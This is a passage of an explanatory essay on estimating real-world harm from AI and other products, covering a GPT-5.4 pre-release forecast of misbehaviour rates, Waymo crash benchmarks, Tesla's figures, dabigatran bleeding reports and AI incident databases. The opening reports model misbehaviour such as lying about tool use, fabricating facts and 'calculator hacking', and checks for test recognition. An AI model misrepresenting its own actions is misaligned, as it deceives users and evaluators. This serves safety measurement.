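| Misbehaviour | Previous model, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
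| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast of its rate was too low by a factor of 21 and predicted a fall, when the rate tripled. The team's main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the assumption that every rate would stay the same, but overall it did not. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on the average score.

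Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation's software and the live product, rather than to changes in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfectly faithful setup, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. As with the drug trials, close imitation seems to matter a great deal, but a later forecast is needed to confirm that fixing the software fixes the errors.

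A model used to detect tests flagged 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations, 5.4 per cent of the real ones, and at least 98.9 per cent of those from traditional evaluations. This makes it less likely that the new model behaved well only because it recognised a test.

A forecast can match the outcome even when both measure harm incorrectly, because a grader that misses a kind of misbehaviour will miss it both before and after release. The study also left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attachments. And a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

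A search found no AI study that matches the breadth of RCT DUPLICATE by checking dozens of log-based comparisons against randomised tests of the same questions. Large developers could probably run such a study with data they already hold. For each past randomised rollout, an analyst who hadn't seen the result would follow a protocol written in advance to estimate the same effect from users who had picked their own model. The gaps between the two sets of estimates would show how much error to expect when a company has only its logs.

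## Waymo's crash record against human drivers

Of all AI products, Waymo's driverless taxis probably have the most developed comparison with an external control. Nobody assigns journeys at random to a Waymo or a human driver, so researchers compare crashes per mile for Waymo's cars and for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo publishes its own comparison online. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than Waymo estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance.

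Waymo's crashes are relatively easy to count, because the cars' sensors record almost every contact and the company has to report crashes to a regulator. Human drivers have no such sensors and often don't report their crashes, so most of the difficulty is in counting crashes in the control group.

### Building the human benchmark

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Until June 2025, they had to report almost any contact that caused even slight damage. Crashes of human-driven cars usually enter public databases only through a police report. In California and Texas, the damage threshold for a report is $1,000, and many drivers don't report crashes that meet it.

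Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, describe how to build a comparable human crash rate from public records. All of them worked for Waymo. Their method has five main steps:

1. Take police reports and official estimates of miles driven from the counties where driverless taxis operate, because crash rates vary from place to place.
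2. Leave out freeways, where the taxis did not yet carry passengers.
3. Keep only cars, vans and light trucks.
4. Count crashed vehicles instead of crashes.
5. Add an estimate of the crashes that drivers never reported to police.

Step 4 corrects the common mistake of counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles when calculating the human rate. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. Waymo's record counts the crashes of each of its cars, so the human figure has to count every vehicle too. The average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting only crashes makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

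For step 5, Scanlon and colleagues used a federal estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes never reach the police. They corrected for this by dividing the reported rate by 0.68, which raises the rate by 47 per cent. The estimate is national, based on a telephone survey and on insurance and police data, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities.

Waymo's injury crash rate was well below the human rate with or without the correction. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) studied Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles and found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles. That was 79 per cent lower than the human rate as reported (1.92) and 85 per cent lower than the corrected rate (2.80). Chance was a bigger problem than the correction, because 0.41 per million over 7.1 million miles is only about three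 crashes.

### One rate ratio, worked through

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, handled unreported crashes differently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed minor crashes from the automated side instead of adding estimated crashes to the human side. They read NHTSA's crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its doors.

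Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 records from several companies. They removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents, and then removed those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, which left 736 with a usable description. They judged that 159 of these would, or might, have led to a police report. Waymo cars without a human driver accounted for 64 of the 159.

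Waymo's cars had driven 49.96 million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had 900,509 police-reported crashes in 222 billion non-freeway miles.

Waymo: 64 / 49.96 = 1.28 crashes per million miles

Human drivers: 900,509 / 222,000 = 4.06 crashes per million miles

Rate ratio: 1.28 / 4.06 = 0.32, or 68 per cent fewer

The approximate formula used for selinexor's confidence intervals also works here, with crashes in place of deaths. It gives a factor of e^(1.96 × √(1/64 + 1/900,509)), or 1.28, and an interval from 0.25 to 0.40, which matches the published interval. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes (64), so adding more human drivers would barely improve the precision.

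| Urban area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

Waymo had only two crashes in Austin, too few to draw much from that row. Differences between cities could confound the pooled figure, because Waymo drove 56 per cent of its miles in Phoenix and human drivers drove 43 per cent of theirs there. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mix of cities gives 3.84 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is 67 per cent lower than that, so the mix of cities makes almost no difference to the pooled figure.

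How Waymo compares with human drivers depends heavily on what counts as a crash. Of Waymo's 64 crashes, Teoh and colleagues were confident that 25 would have led to a police report and classed the other 39 as "maybe". Waymo's crash rate would be 88 per cent below the human rate if only the 25 were counted, but 83 per cent above it if all 372 of its driverless incidents in the cleaned data were counted, including the slightest bumps. Counting all 372 is unfair because human drivers rarely report a bump at walking pace, but a critic could produce the 83 per cent figure from the same public records.

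The judgments seem to reflect real differences between the incidents. According to the reports, police were involved in 68 per cent of the incidents the researchers coded as reportable, 42 per cent of the "maybes" and 16 per cent of the rest.

### Who held the data

Later analyses have covered many more miles than the first. A follow-up by Waymo's researchers covered 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports the follow-up's main results, including 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes.

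| Analysis | Driverless miles | Outcome | Waymo v. human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Who did the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 7.1 million | Any injury | 0.41 v. 2.80 | 85% lower | Waymo |
| Follow-up, from eWeek | 56.7 million | Suspected serious injury | – | 85% lower | Waymo |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Police-reportable crash | 1.28 v. 4.06 | 68% lower | Insurance institute |
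| Waymo's website | 271.3 million | Any injury | 0.67 v. 3.77 | 82% lower | Waymo |

In all four comparisons, the figures for human drivers come from government records, and Waymo's crash data come from the reports it has to file with NHTSA. Waymo is the only source for its mileage, which NHTSA doesn't require companies to report. Even the insurance institute had to take the mileage from a paper by Waymo's staff.

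If Waymo's cars crashed as often as human drivers, the company would have had to overstate its mileage about threefold to show a 68 per cent reduction, which is hard to believe. Unreported crashes are a more realistic worry. In 2024, NHTSA announced a consent order with Cruise, then a rival, which had failed to report fully on a crash involving a pedestrian. But the other people in an injury crash can go to the police or an insurer, so a company would struggle to hide many such crashes. Insurance claims give similar results. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that covered 25 million miles and found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injury.

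Waymo's 82 per cent reduction depends partly on the correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and the reduction about 74 per cent. Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury rate, since a taxi on its way to collect a passenger has no one inside to injure. Teoh and colleagues found no one aboard in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes. Airbag crashes, which were also 82 per cent less frequent, are a useful check on both problems, because Waymo applies no correction to the human figure and its airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car.

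The choice of comparison area has a larger effect. In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.27 for Teoh and colleagues. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo then drove mainly in San Francisco. Waymo bases its benchmark on county records and gives more weight to the streets its cars use most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. Waymo's latest San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90 per cent below its own benchmark but only 47 per cent below that of Teoh and colleagues.

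Waymo's benchmark is the closer match, the kind FDA's reviewers wanted for selinexor, but it also relies on more modelling. Waymo's crash rate is lower than human drivers' with either benchmark, though anyone quoting the exact size of the reduction in San Francisco should say which one they used.

Some differences remain in both. Crashes are more frequent late at night, but the official mileage figures are annual averages, so analysts can't match on time of day. The human average also includes people who are drunk, texting or driving old cars. It is the right benchmark for deciding whether replacing today's drivers would reduce crashes, but beating it doesn't show that a car drives as well as a sober, attentive person. The Swiss Re study made the test somewhat harder by comparing Waymo only with recent car models, and still found 86 per cent fewer property claims and 90 per cent fewer injury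 claims.

### The RAVE checklist

Road-safety researchers now have something like FDA's list of factors. In January 2024, specialists from universities, insurers and driverless-car companies met in Washington to agree on how to make these comparisons. *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) sets out the fifteen recommendations that resulted. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation.

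| Group | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Quality and validity | 1. Make the crash and mileage data compatible. 2. Aim for accuracy, but make conservative choices where doubt remains. 3. Prefer outcomes that researchers can measure directly. 4. Consider adjusting outcome data where direct measures fall short. 5. Quantify uncertainty. |
| Transparency | 6. Cite every data source. 7. Publish descriptive statistics for both groups. 8. Describe the vehicles and where they operate. 9. Document each step of the analysis. 10. State the limitations. |
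| Interpretation | 11. Build on earlier research and justify the scope. 12. Ask clear, specific questions. 13. Keep conclusions within what the study design supports. 14. Take care when reasoning from one level of severity to another. 15. Give crashes per mile, not miles per crash. |

Under the first recommendation, compatible data, the checklist marks reporting rules and units as "required" but driving conditions, including road type and time of day, only as "recommended". FDA was stricter with selinexor and omburtamab, where differences between the groups were a main reason it rejected the comparison. The checklist is more lenient partly because nobody records how many miles people drive in specific conditions, such as on wet roads at 2 a.m.

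In the second recommendation, a conservative choice is one that makes the automated car look worse. Teoh and colleagues made such a choice when they counted every "maybe" against Waymo. The reasoning is that if an estimate has to be wrong, one that probably understates the car's safety serves readers better. Where no choice is clearly conservative, the checklist suggests repeating the analysis under different assumptions. Kusano and colleagues did this by reporting results with and without the correction for unreported crashes.

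FDA treats fixing the analysis before seeing the results as essential, but none of the fifteen recommendations requires it. Waymo's researchers have since come close to asking for it in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, where Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues advise companies to publish their benchmarks while they still have few miles and to choose the study period before analysing the data. Waymo published its human benchmarks in 2023, when it had about 7 million driverless miles, but added the weighting by street later.

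### No deaths in 50 million miles

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes among the driverless cars from 2021 to 2024. The 95 per cent upper bound used earlier for chatbot conversations, *p* ≈ 3/*n*, also applies here, with *p* now the chance of a fatal crash in each of *n* miles. The 3 comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance of no fatal crashes, to 0.05 and taking logarithms. That gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00, and ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. The US road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars' rate was no higher, a company would need 3 / 1.09 × 100 million, or about 275 million miles, without a death. At the 2024 rate of 1.20, it would need 250 million.

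Those figures use deaths per mile, so they have the unit problem from step 4. A crash that kills one person may involve several vehicles, and the crash would count in each vehicle's record. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 0.022 times per million miles. On that measure, a company needs only about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

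Waymo's 50 million miles were not enough by either measure. The upper bound on its fatal crash rate is 3/50, or 0.06 per million miles, 2.7 times the human rate. Average human drivers would be expected to have 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, with a 33 per cent chance of having none.

Waymo has driven 271 million miles, more than the required 136 million, but the rule applies only if there have been no fatal crashes. One fatal crash raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7 and the required distance to about 215 million miles. Waymo's website gives no separate figure for fatal crashes. The company says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result, and it includes deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category.

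The calculation also treats every mile as a test of the same car. Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the car on the road today may differ from the one that drove many of the recorded miles. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, described this to Fortune as a weakness of Waymo's record as a whole. Waymo replies that its growth gives recent miles most of the weight, and it did drive more than four-fifths of the 271 million miles after the end of 2024. But if a new version has driven 10 million miles without a fatal crash, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its fatal crash rate of nearly 14 times the human rate.

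### From minor crashes to fatal ones

RAVE's fourteenth recommendation is not to assume that fatal crashes fall by the same percentage as injury crashes, even when fatal crashes are too rare to compare directly. Crashes of different severity have different causes, so a car with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes may not have 82 per cent fewer fatal ones.

Waymo's results differ greatly between types of crash. Compared with its human benchmark, it had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. If severe crashes had a different mix of types, their overall reduction would also be different.

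So far the reduction has been larger for worse crashes. Teoh and colleagues found 68 per cent fewer crashes of all kinds and 81 per cent fewer with injuries. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about 3 instead of the 58 it would have expected from human drivers. Fewer deaths are also plausible because speeding, drunkenness, distraction and unfastened seat belts contribute to many fatal crashes, and Waymo designed its system to avoid them. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

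However, these arguments concern the ways people crash, and software may fail in ways that people don't. Suppose a driverless car avoids 95 per cent of the fatal crashes human drivers have but introduces a new kind of fatal crash once every 100 million miles. Human drivers are in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so the car would be in about 1.1, made up of 0.11 of the human kind and 1 of the new kind. The true reduction would be 50 per cent. A 50-million-mile record would have a 61 per cent chance of containing no crash of the new kind, and counts of minor crashes might not reveal the problem.

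The history of driverless cars offers some support for this worry. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and later a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Nearly all human drivers would notice that they were dragging someone. Both programmes eventually shut down.

A chatbot company has the same problem if it measures mildly bad answers, which are common, and draws conclusions about suicides or biological weapons. It would first need evidence that whatever reduces mild failures also reduces severe ones.

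### What city streets say about freeways

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. On 11 November 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Six days earlier, three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a second incident, on Highway 280, in which a Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

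Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips everywhere. It had allowed them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo had also paused these trips after similar incidents in May, and had made changes before gradually resuming service in late July. The department found that Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite those changes.

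The 82 per cent figure does not cover freeways. Waymo's human benchmark excludes them, and the company says it has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. Teoh and colleagues' data contain no driverless freeway miles, although 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes in those areas happened on freeways. An analyst can reweight a record to fit a different mix of roads, as with the two groups of insulin patients, only if it contains enough miles on each kind of road. FDA would call this a failure of generalisability. Freeway speeds are higher and the hazards differ, so good performance at city intersections is weak evidence of how the cars would handle a closed lane on Highway 101.

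Even a large freeway crash record might have missed the problem of driverless cars entering lanes closed for construction. A construction crew would reasonably object to this, but Waymo said that the recent incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so a crash count would not include them.

The department could act without a crash rate because it had documented cases of a dangerous behaviour and evidence that an earlier fix had failed, which is enough to show that a hazard exists. Those cases could not show whether Waymo is more dangerous than human drivers on freeways. That comparison would require knowing how many freeway miles Waymo has driven and how often people drive into closed lanes. Waymo's city record is compatible with the freeway ban because they concern different roads and different outcomes.

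### Tesla's figures

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), can steer and brake, but a human driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. For years, Tesla has published the average number of miles its customers drive per crash with the software on, alongside a much lower figure for US drivers in general.

Critics' main objection is that drivers use Autopilot largely on freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. In an invented example, drivers crash once per million miles on freeways and four times per million elsewhere, whether or not the software is on. If 90 per cent of miles with the software on are on freeways, the rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4, or 1.3 crashes per million miles. If ordinary drivers do 30 per cent of their miles on freeways, their rate is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4, or 3.1. The software would therefore wrongly appear to prevent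 58 per cent of crashes. Critics add that Teslas are newer than the average car, and that Tesla counts only crashes severe enough to fire an airbag or similar restraint, while the national count includes milder ones.

Tesla has a reasonable case too. Its cars record crashes automatically, so it doesn't depend on drivers to report them. It counts a crash against the software if the software was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, so it includes crashes where the software switched off at the last moment. It also publishes a figure for Teslas driven without the software, which makes the cars being compared more alike, and its newer figures separate highways from other roads. For someone deciding whether to buy a Tesla, the combined performance of driver and software is the right measure.

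But drivers still choose when to switch the software on. If someone takes over because of heavy rain and crashes a minute later, the crash counts as unassisted driving. The software is therefore credited with the easier miles, even when the car and the road are the same. These figures also can't show how the software would perform alone. Scanlon and colleagues make this point in the RAVE checklist about early tests of driverless cars, in which a human supervisor could prevent crashes that the software would have caused.

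The checklist also advises against reporting miles per crash, the measure Tesla uses, because readers tend to misjudge differences on that scale. An increase from 750,000 to 1 million miles per crash looks the same size as one from 250,000 to 500,000, but the first means 25 per cent fewer crashes over the same distance, and the second 50 per cent fewer. Outsiders could convert Tesla's figures to crashes per mile with simple arithmetic. To adjust for differences in where the cars drive, they would need Tesla to provide a list of individual crashes and mileage broken down by small areas of the map, as Waymo already does.

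## Harm reports without a denominator: dabigatran and AI incidents

Outsiders can calculate Waymo's crash rate because the company publishes its mileage. Few AI companies publish anything comparable, so people often judge whether AI is becoming more dangerous by counting incident reports. Drug regulators have received similar reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers for decades. The blood thinner dabigatran shows how misleading such counts can be, because FDA later studied the same question using two better sources.

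### Three answers about bleeding

The FDA approved dabigatran, sold as Pradaxa, in October 2010 to prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. The main alternative was warfarin, which had been on the market for more than 50 years. Both drugs make blood clot less easily and can cause serious bleeding. In RE-LY, the randomised trial of 18,000 patients that supported the approval, major bleeding was about equally common with the two drugs.

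In the reports sent to FDA, dabigatran looked much more dangerous than warfarin. NEJM's *Growing Popularity of Dabigatran Leads to Increased Complications* (2012) gives 2011 counts of 3,781 serious adverse events for dabigatran, including 542 deaths, and 1,106 for warfarin, including 72 deaths. QuarterWatch, which compiled the counts, accepted that people may report more about a new, heavily promoted drug. It still saw a strong signal, because 79 per cent of the dabigatran reports came from health professionals, who already knew that the drug could cause bleeding.

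FDA then turned to Mini-Sentinel, the pilot version of its Sentinel system. Insurance claims also cover patients who took a drug and didn't bleed, so FDA could calculate rates. FDA's *Modular Program Report* covers people with atrial fibrillation who had just started one of the drugs. It gives these rates of gastrointestinal (GI) bleeding, meaning bleeding in the stomach or intestines:

Dabigatran: 16 bleeds in 1.03 million days of use, or 1.6 per 100,000 days

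Warfarin: 160 bleeds in 4.57 million days of use, or 3.5 per 100,000 days

Bleeding in the brain was also less common on dabigatran. Ross Southworth, Reichman and Unger discussed these results for the FDA in *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* (2013). They called the large number of reports an example of "stimulated reporting", according to CardioExchange's *FDA Officials Calm Concerns Over Excessive Bleeding with Dabigatran* (2013). They also acknowledged that they had not adjusted for confounding or checked the claims against medical records (MM+M, 2013).

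FDA's next study was larger and did adjust for confounding. It matched new users of dabigatran and warfarin among more than 134,000 Medicare patients aged 65 or over. FDA (2014) reports that brain bleeding was again much rarer on dabigatran, but GI bleeding was 28 per cent more common. Randomised trials also found more GI bleeding on dabigatran. NHS's *A Comparison of Results of the US Food and Drug Administration's Mini-Sentinel* summarises a pooled analysis that put the risk at 1.41 times that on warfarin.

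The table shows these results beside the report counts for January 2010 to June 2012. The counts come from a conference analysis by the pharmacist Kevin McConeghy, described in the news item *Pradaxa and Bleeding Fatalities* (2013).

| Source | GI bleeding, dabigatran v. warfarin | Ratio | Brain bleeding, dabigatran v. warfarin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to FDA | 1,352 v. 162 reports | 8.3 | 280 v. 69 reports | 4.1 |
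| Insurance claims, unadjusted | 1.6 v. 3.5 per 100,000 days | 0.44 | 0.8 v. 2.4 per 100,000 days | 0.33 |
| Medicare records, adjusted | 34.2 v. 26.5 per 1,000 patient-years | 1.28 | 3.3 v. 9.6 per 1,000 patient-years | 0.34 |
| Pooled randomised trials | – | 1.41 | – | – |

The insurance claims corrected the reports' huge error on brain bleeding but showed the wrong direction for GI bleeding. Chance is unlikely to explain the GI error, because the approximate formula used for Waymo's crashes gives an interval of 0.27 to 0.74 around the ratio of 0.44, well below 1.28.

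FDA suspected that age was responsible. Everyone in the Medicare study was at least 65, compared with about two-thirds of the dabigatran users in the insurance data. In RE-LY, the risk of GI bleeding on dabigatran relative to warfarin increased with age. Age could also confound the unadjusted comparison if warfarin users were older. A second *Modular Program Report*, which included patients without atrial fibrillation, shows 0.9 GI bleeds per 100,000 days among dabigatran users aged 55 to 64 and 3.4 among those aged 75 to 84.

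But if the true ratio was 1.28 in both populations, the warfarin users in the insurance data must have been 2.9 times as prone to bleeding as the dabigatran users for reasons other than the drugs. Age could produce a gap that large only if nearly all the warfarin users were in the older group and nearly all the dabigatran users were in the younger one. Age probably explains only part of the gap, and FDA was still investigating in 2014.

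In the Medicare study, dabigatran users had about eight more GI bleeds per 1,000 patient-years than warfarin users, but about six fewer brain bleeds, and their death rate was 14 per cent lower. The FDA left dabigatran's label unchanged. The FDA's David Graham and colleagues later found that US doctors were prescribing a rival drug, rivaroxaban, two to three times as often as dabigatran, MDedge reports. Rivaroxaban turned out to cause substantially more bleeding than dabigatran. Graham's team suggested that the case reports had given some doctors a mistaken idea of dabigatran's risks.

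### Why the counts were so far out

FDA had warned from the start against comparing the counts. FDA (2011) said that whether anyone reports a harm depends partly on how long the drug has been on sale, whether the label mentions the harm, and how much publicity it has had. Doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding, so they had little reason to report another case. FDA (2012) called a simple comparison of the two counts "misleading".

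The Medicare results suggest that a GI bleed on dabigatran was about 6.5 times as likely to be reported as one on warfarin (8.3 / 1.28), and a brain bleed about 12 times as likely (4.1 / 0.34). This rough estimate assumes that equal numbers of people took the two drugs. Warfarin had about four times as many new users in the insurance data, so the real gap was probably wider.

Even with a denominator, the reports couldn't settle whether dabigatran was more dangerous in ordinary use than in the RE-LY trial. McConeghy divided reported deaths from bleeding by an estimate of dabigatran use, 232,000 patient-years in 2011, and got 95 deaths per 100,000 patient-years. This was a minimum, because many bleeds go unreported. He calculated that if people had reported fewer than one bleed in three, patients might be dying of bleeding more often than in RE-LY, but nobody knew what share had been reported.

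The reports were also misleading about how severe the bleeds were. Sixteen per cent of the reported dabigatran bleeds were fatal, compared with 8 per cent for warfarin. But in the drug's clinical trials, 9 per cent of patients with a major bleed on dabigatran died within 30 days, compared with 13 per cent on warfarin.

Duplicate reports add to the confusion, since a doctor, a patient and a manufacturer can all report the same bleed. *Adverse reaction profiles of hemorrhagic adverse reactions caused by direct oral anticoagulants* started with 8.87 million reports that the FDA received from 2004 to 2016. Removing duplicates left 7.35 million, 17 per cent fewer. A report also records only a suspicion that the drug caused the bleed. Most people with atrial fibrillation are old, and some would have bled without taking either drug.

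### Comparing shares instead of counts

Analysts can partly work around a missing denominator with a disproportionality measure, which tests whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of a product's reports. McConeghy's counts fill the two-by-two table this needs:

| | Reports of bleeding | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Dabigatran | 2,453 | 10,128 |
| Warfarin | 590 | 3,934 |

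The reporting odds ratio divides the odds that a dabigatran report concerns bleeding by the same odds for warfarin:

(2,453 / 10,128) / (590 / 3,934) = 0.242 / 0.150 = 1.6

If dabigatran had ten times as many users, or if its users were ten times as likely to report every kind of problem, both numbers in its row would be ten times larger and the ratio would still be 1.6. The ratio is therefore much better than a raw count. But publicity about bleeding specifically encourages reports of bleeding. If news stories had doubled the number of dabigatran bleeding reports, the ratio without those stories would have been 0.8, reversing the comparison.

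For brain bleeding, the same calculation gives 1.5, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.1 to 1.9. An analyst would call that a statistically significant warning about dabigatran, although the Medicare patients on dabigatran had about a third as many brain bleeds as those on warfarin.

The result also depends on the comparison group. *Adverse reaction profiles* gives a ratio of 16.9 for dabigatran and GI bleeding, with FDA's whole database as the comparison. With warfarin as the comparison, McConeghy's counts give 3.2. Most drugs don't cause bleeding, so almost any blood thinner will have a high ratio when compared with the whole database. Regulators can use these ratios to choose which of many thousands of drug and harm combinations to investigate first, but not to measure how much more dangerous one drug is than another.

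An analyst could do the same with AI incidents, for example by comparing the share of incident reports that concern self-harm for two chatbots. The ratio would have the same weakness, because journalists who have covered one suicide linked to a chatbot will probably look for others linked to the same product.

### Three records of AI incidents

People who follow AI harms mostly use the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AI Incident Tracker from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), the MIT tracker classifies the AI Incident Database's records by type of risk and severity of harm. It has no other source of cases. Mengesha and colleagues describe how the database and the OECD monitor work and give their totals for mid-2026.

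| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| How cases enter | Volunteers submit them, mostly as news articles, and human editors review them | A news platform supplies groups of articles, and language models filter them | From the AI Incident Database |
| What counts | An alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | An event in which AI leads, directly or indirectly, to one of a list of harms; "hazards" could plausibly do so | As in the AI Incident Database |
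| Duplicates | Editors group reports on the same incident, and sometimes group related incidents | Software groups articles within four days of each other | As in the AI Incident Database |
| Total | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | No additional cases |

The OECD monitor's total is more than six times as large, partly because of how it counts. News outlets often return to an incident months later, when a family sues or a magazine publishes a long article, and the monitor can count that coverage as a new incident under the four-day rule. It also picks up stories that discuss a danger without describing a particular event.

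The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates but depends on a small group of people, with 123 named contributors sending 84 per cent of its 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors submit cases they happen to read about, so submissions could fall because a few active volunteers lost interest.

### When every count rises

Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. They also used company figures and surveys to estimate how many such conversations took place.

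| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Harms those entries describe | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |

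Depending on the measure, harm grew by a factor of 1.7, 3, 6, nearly 10 or at least 5,000. Two entries account for nearly all of the increase of at least 5,000-fold, and one of them records OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. Publishing such a figure can therefore make a company's record look far worse than that of a rival that publishes nothing.

The last two rows suggest that chatbots responded badly in 60 per cent of these conversations in 2024 and 33 per cent in 2025. If so, they became safer per conversation even though every count of harm rose. More people were harmed, which matters to anyone planning crisis services, but it would be wrong to conclude that the models got worse.

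I would not put much weight on the percentages themselves.

Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, including companion chatbots, which are popular with teenagers and may behave differently. OpenAI had measured bad responses on deliberately challenging conversations, so the true shares of bad responses were probably lower in both years. Mengesha and colleagues' model gives a 59 per cent probability that harm per conversation fell while use grew, a 10 per cent probability that it rose, and a 32 per cent probability that the data can't show either.

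### What the news leaves out

The databases share a source, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* combined the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and the AIAAIC repository, and found that the incidents in all three came from news media. As described earlier, news-based records matched California's collision reports only weakly, which shows how poorly news coverage can track events.

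Coverage also changes over time. Publicity raises the number of reported incidents, but as AI becomes routine, journalists may stop covering failures that would once have made headlines, much as doctors stopped reporting bleeding in patients on warfarin. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, suggests that the drop in coverage is probably much the larger effect, but nobody has measured either effect well enough to correct the counts.

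Editors' choices affect which harms and companies appear. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that coverage of AI risks varied by country and, within the US, by outlets' political leaning. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, OpenAI had more than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. That could be because OpenAI's products are dangerous, or only because they are famous and very widely used.

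A low count of reports does not show that harm is rare. Before a harm enters a database, someone has to detect it, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it. Whoever runs the database then has to pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. If half of the remaining cases passed each of these six stages, only one in 64 would be counted. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few journalists write in English. Thousands of people could be refused loans without a single entry appearing in the database.

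*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children. It says incident records probably undercount slow harms, such as emotional dependence and subtle persuasion. None of the incidents includes a child's own account.

AI-enabled medical devices have a formal reporting system, but the same stages apply. If software that reads scans misses a tumour, the doctor may not discover the error for months, and may then blame the scan or their own judgment. If the hospital reports the missed tumour without mentioning the software, FDA can't tell from the report that AI was involved.

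### What reports are good for

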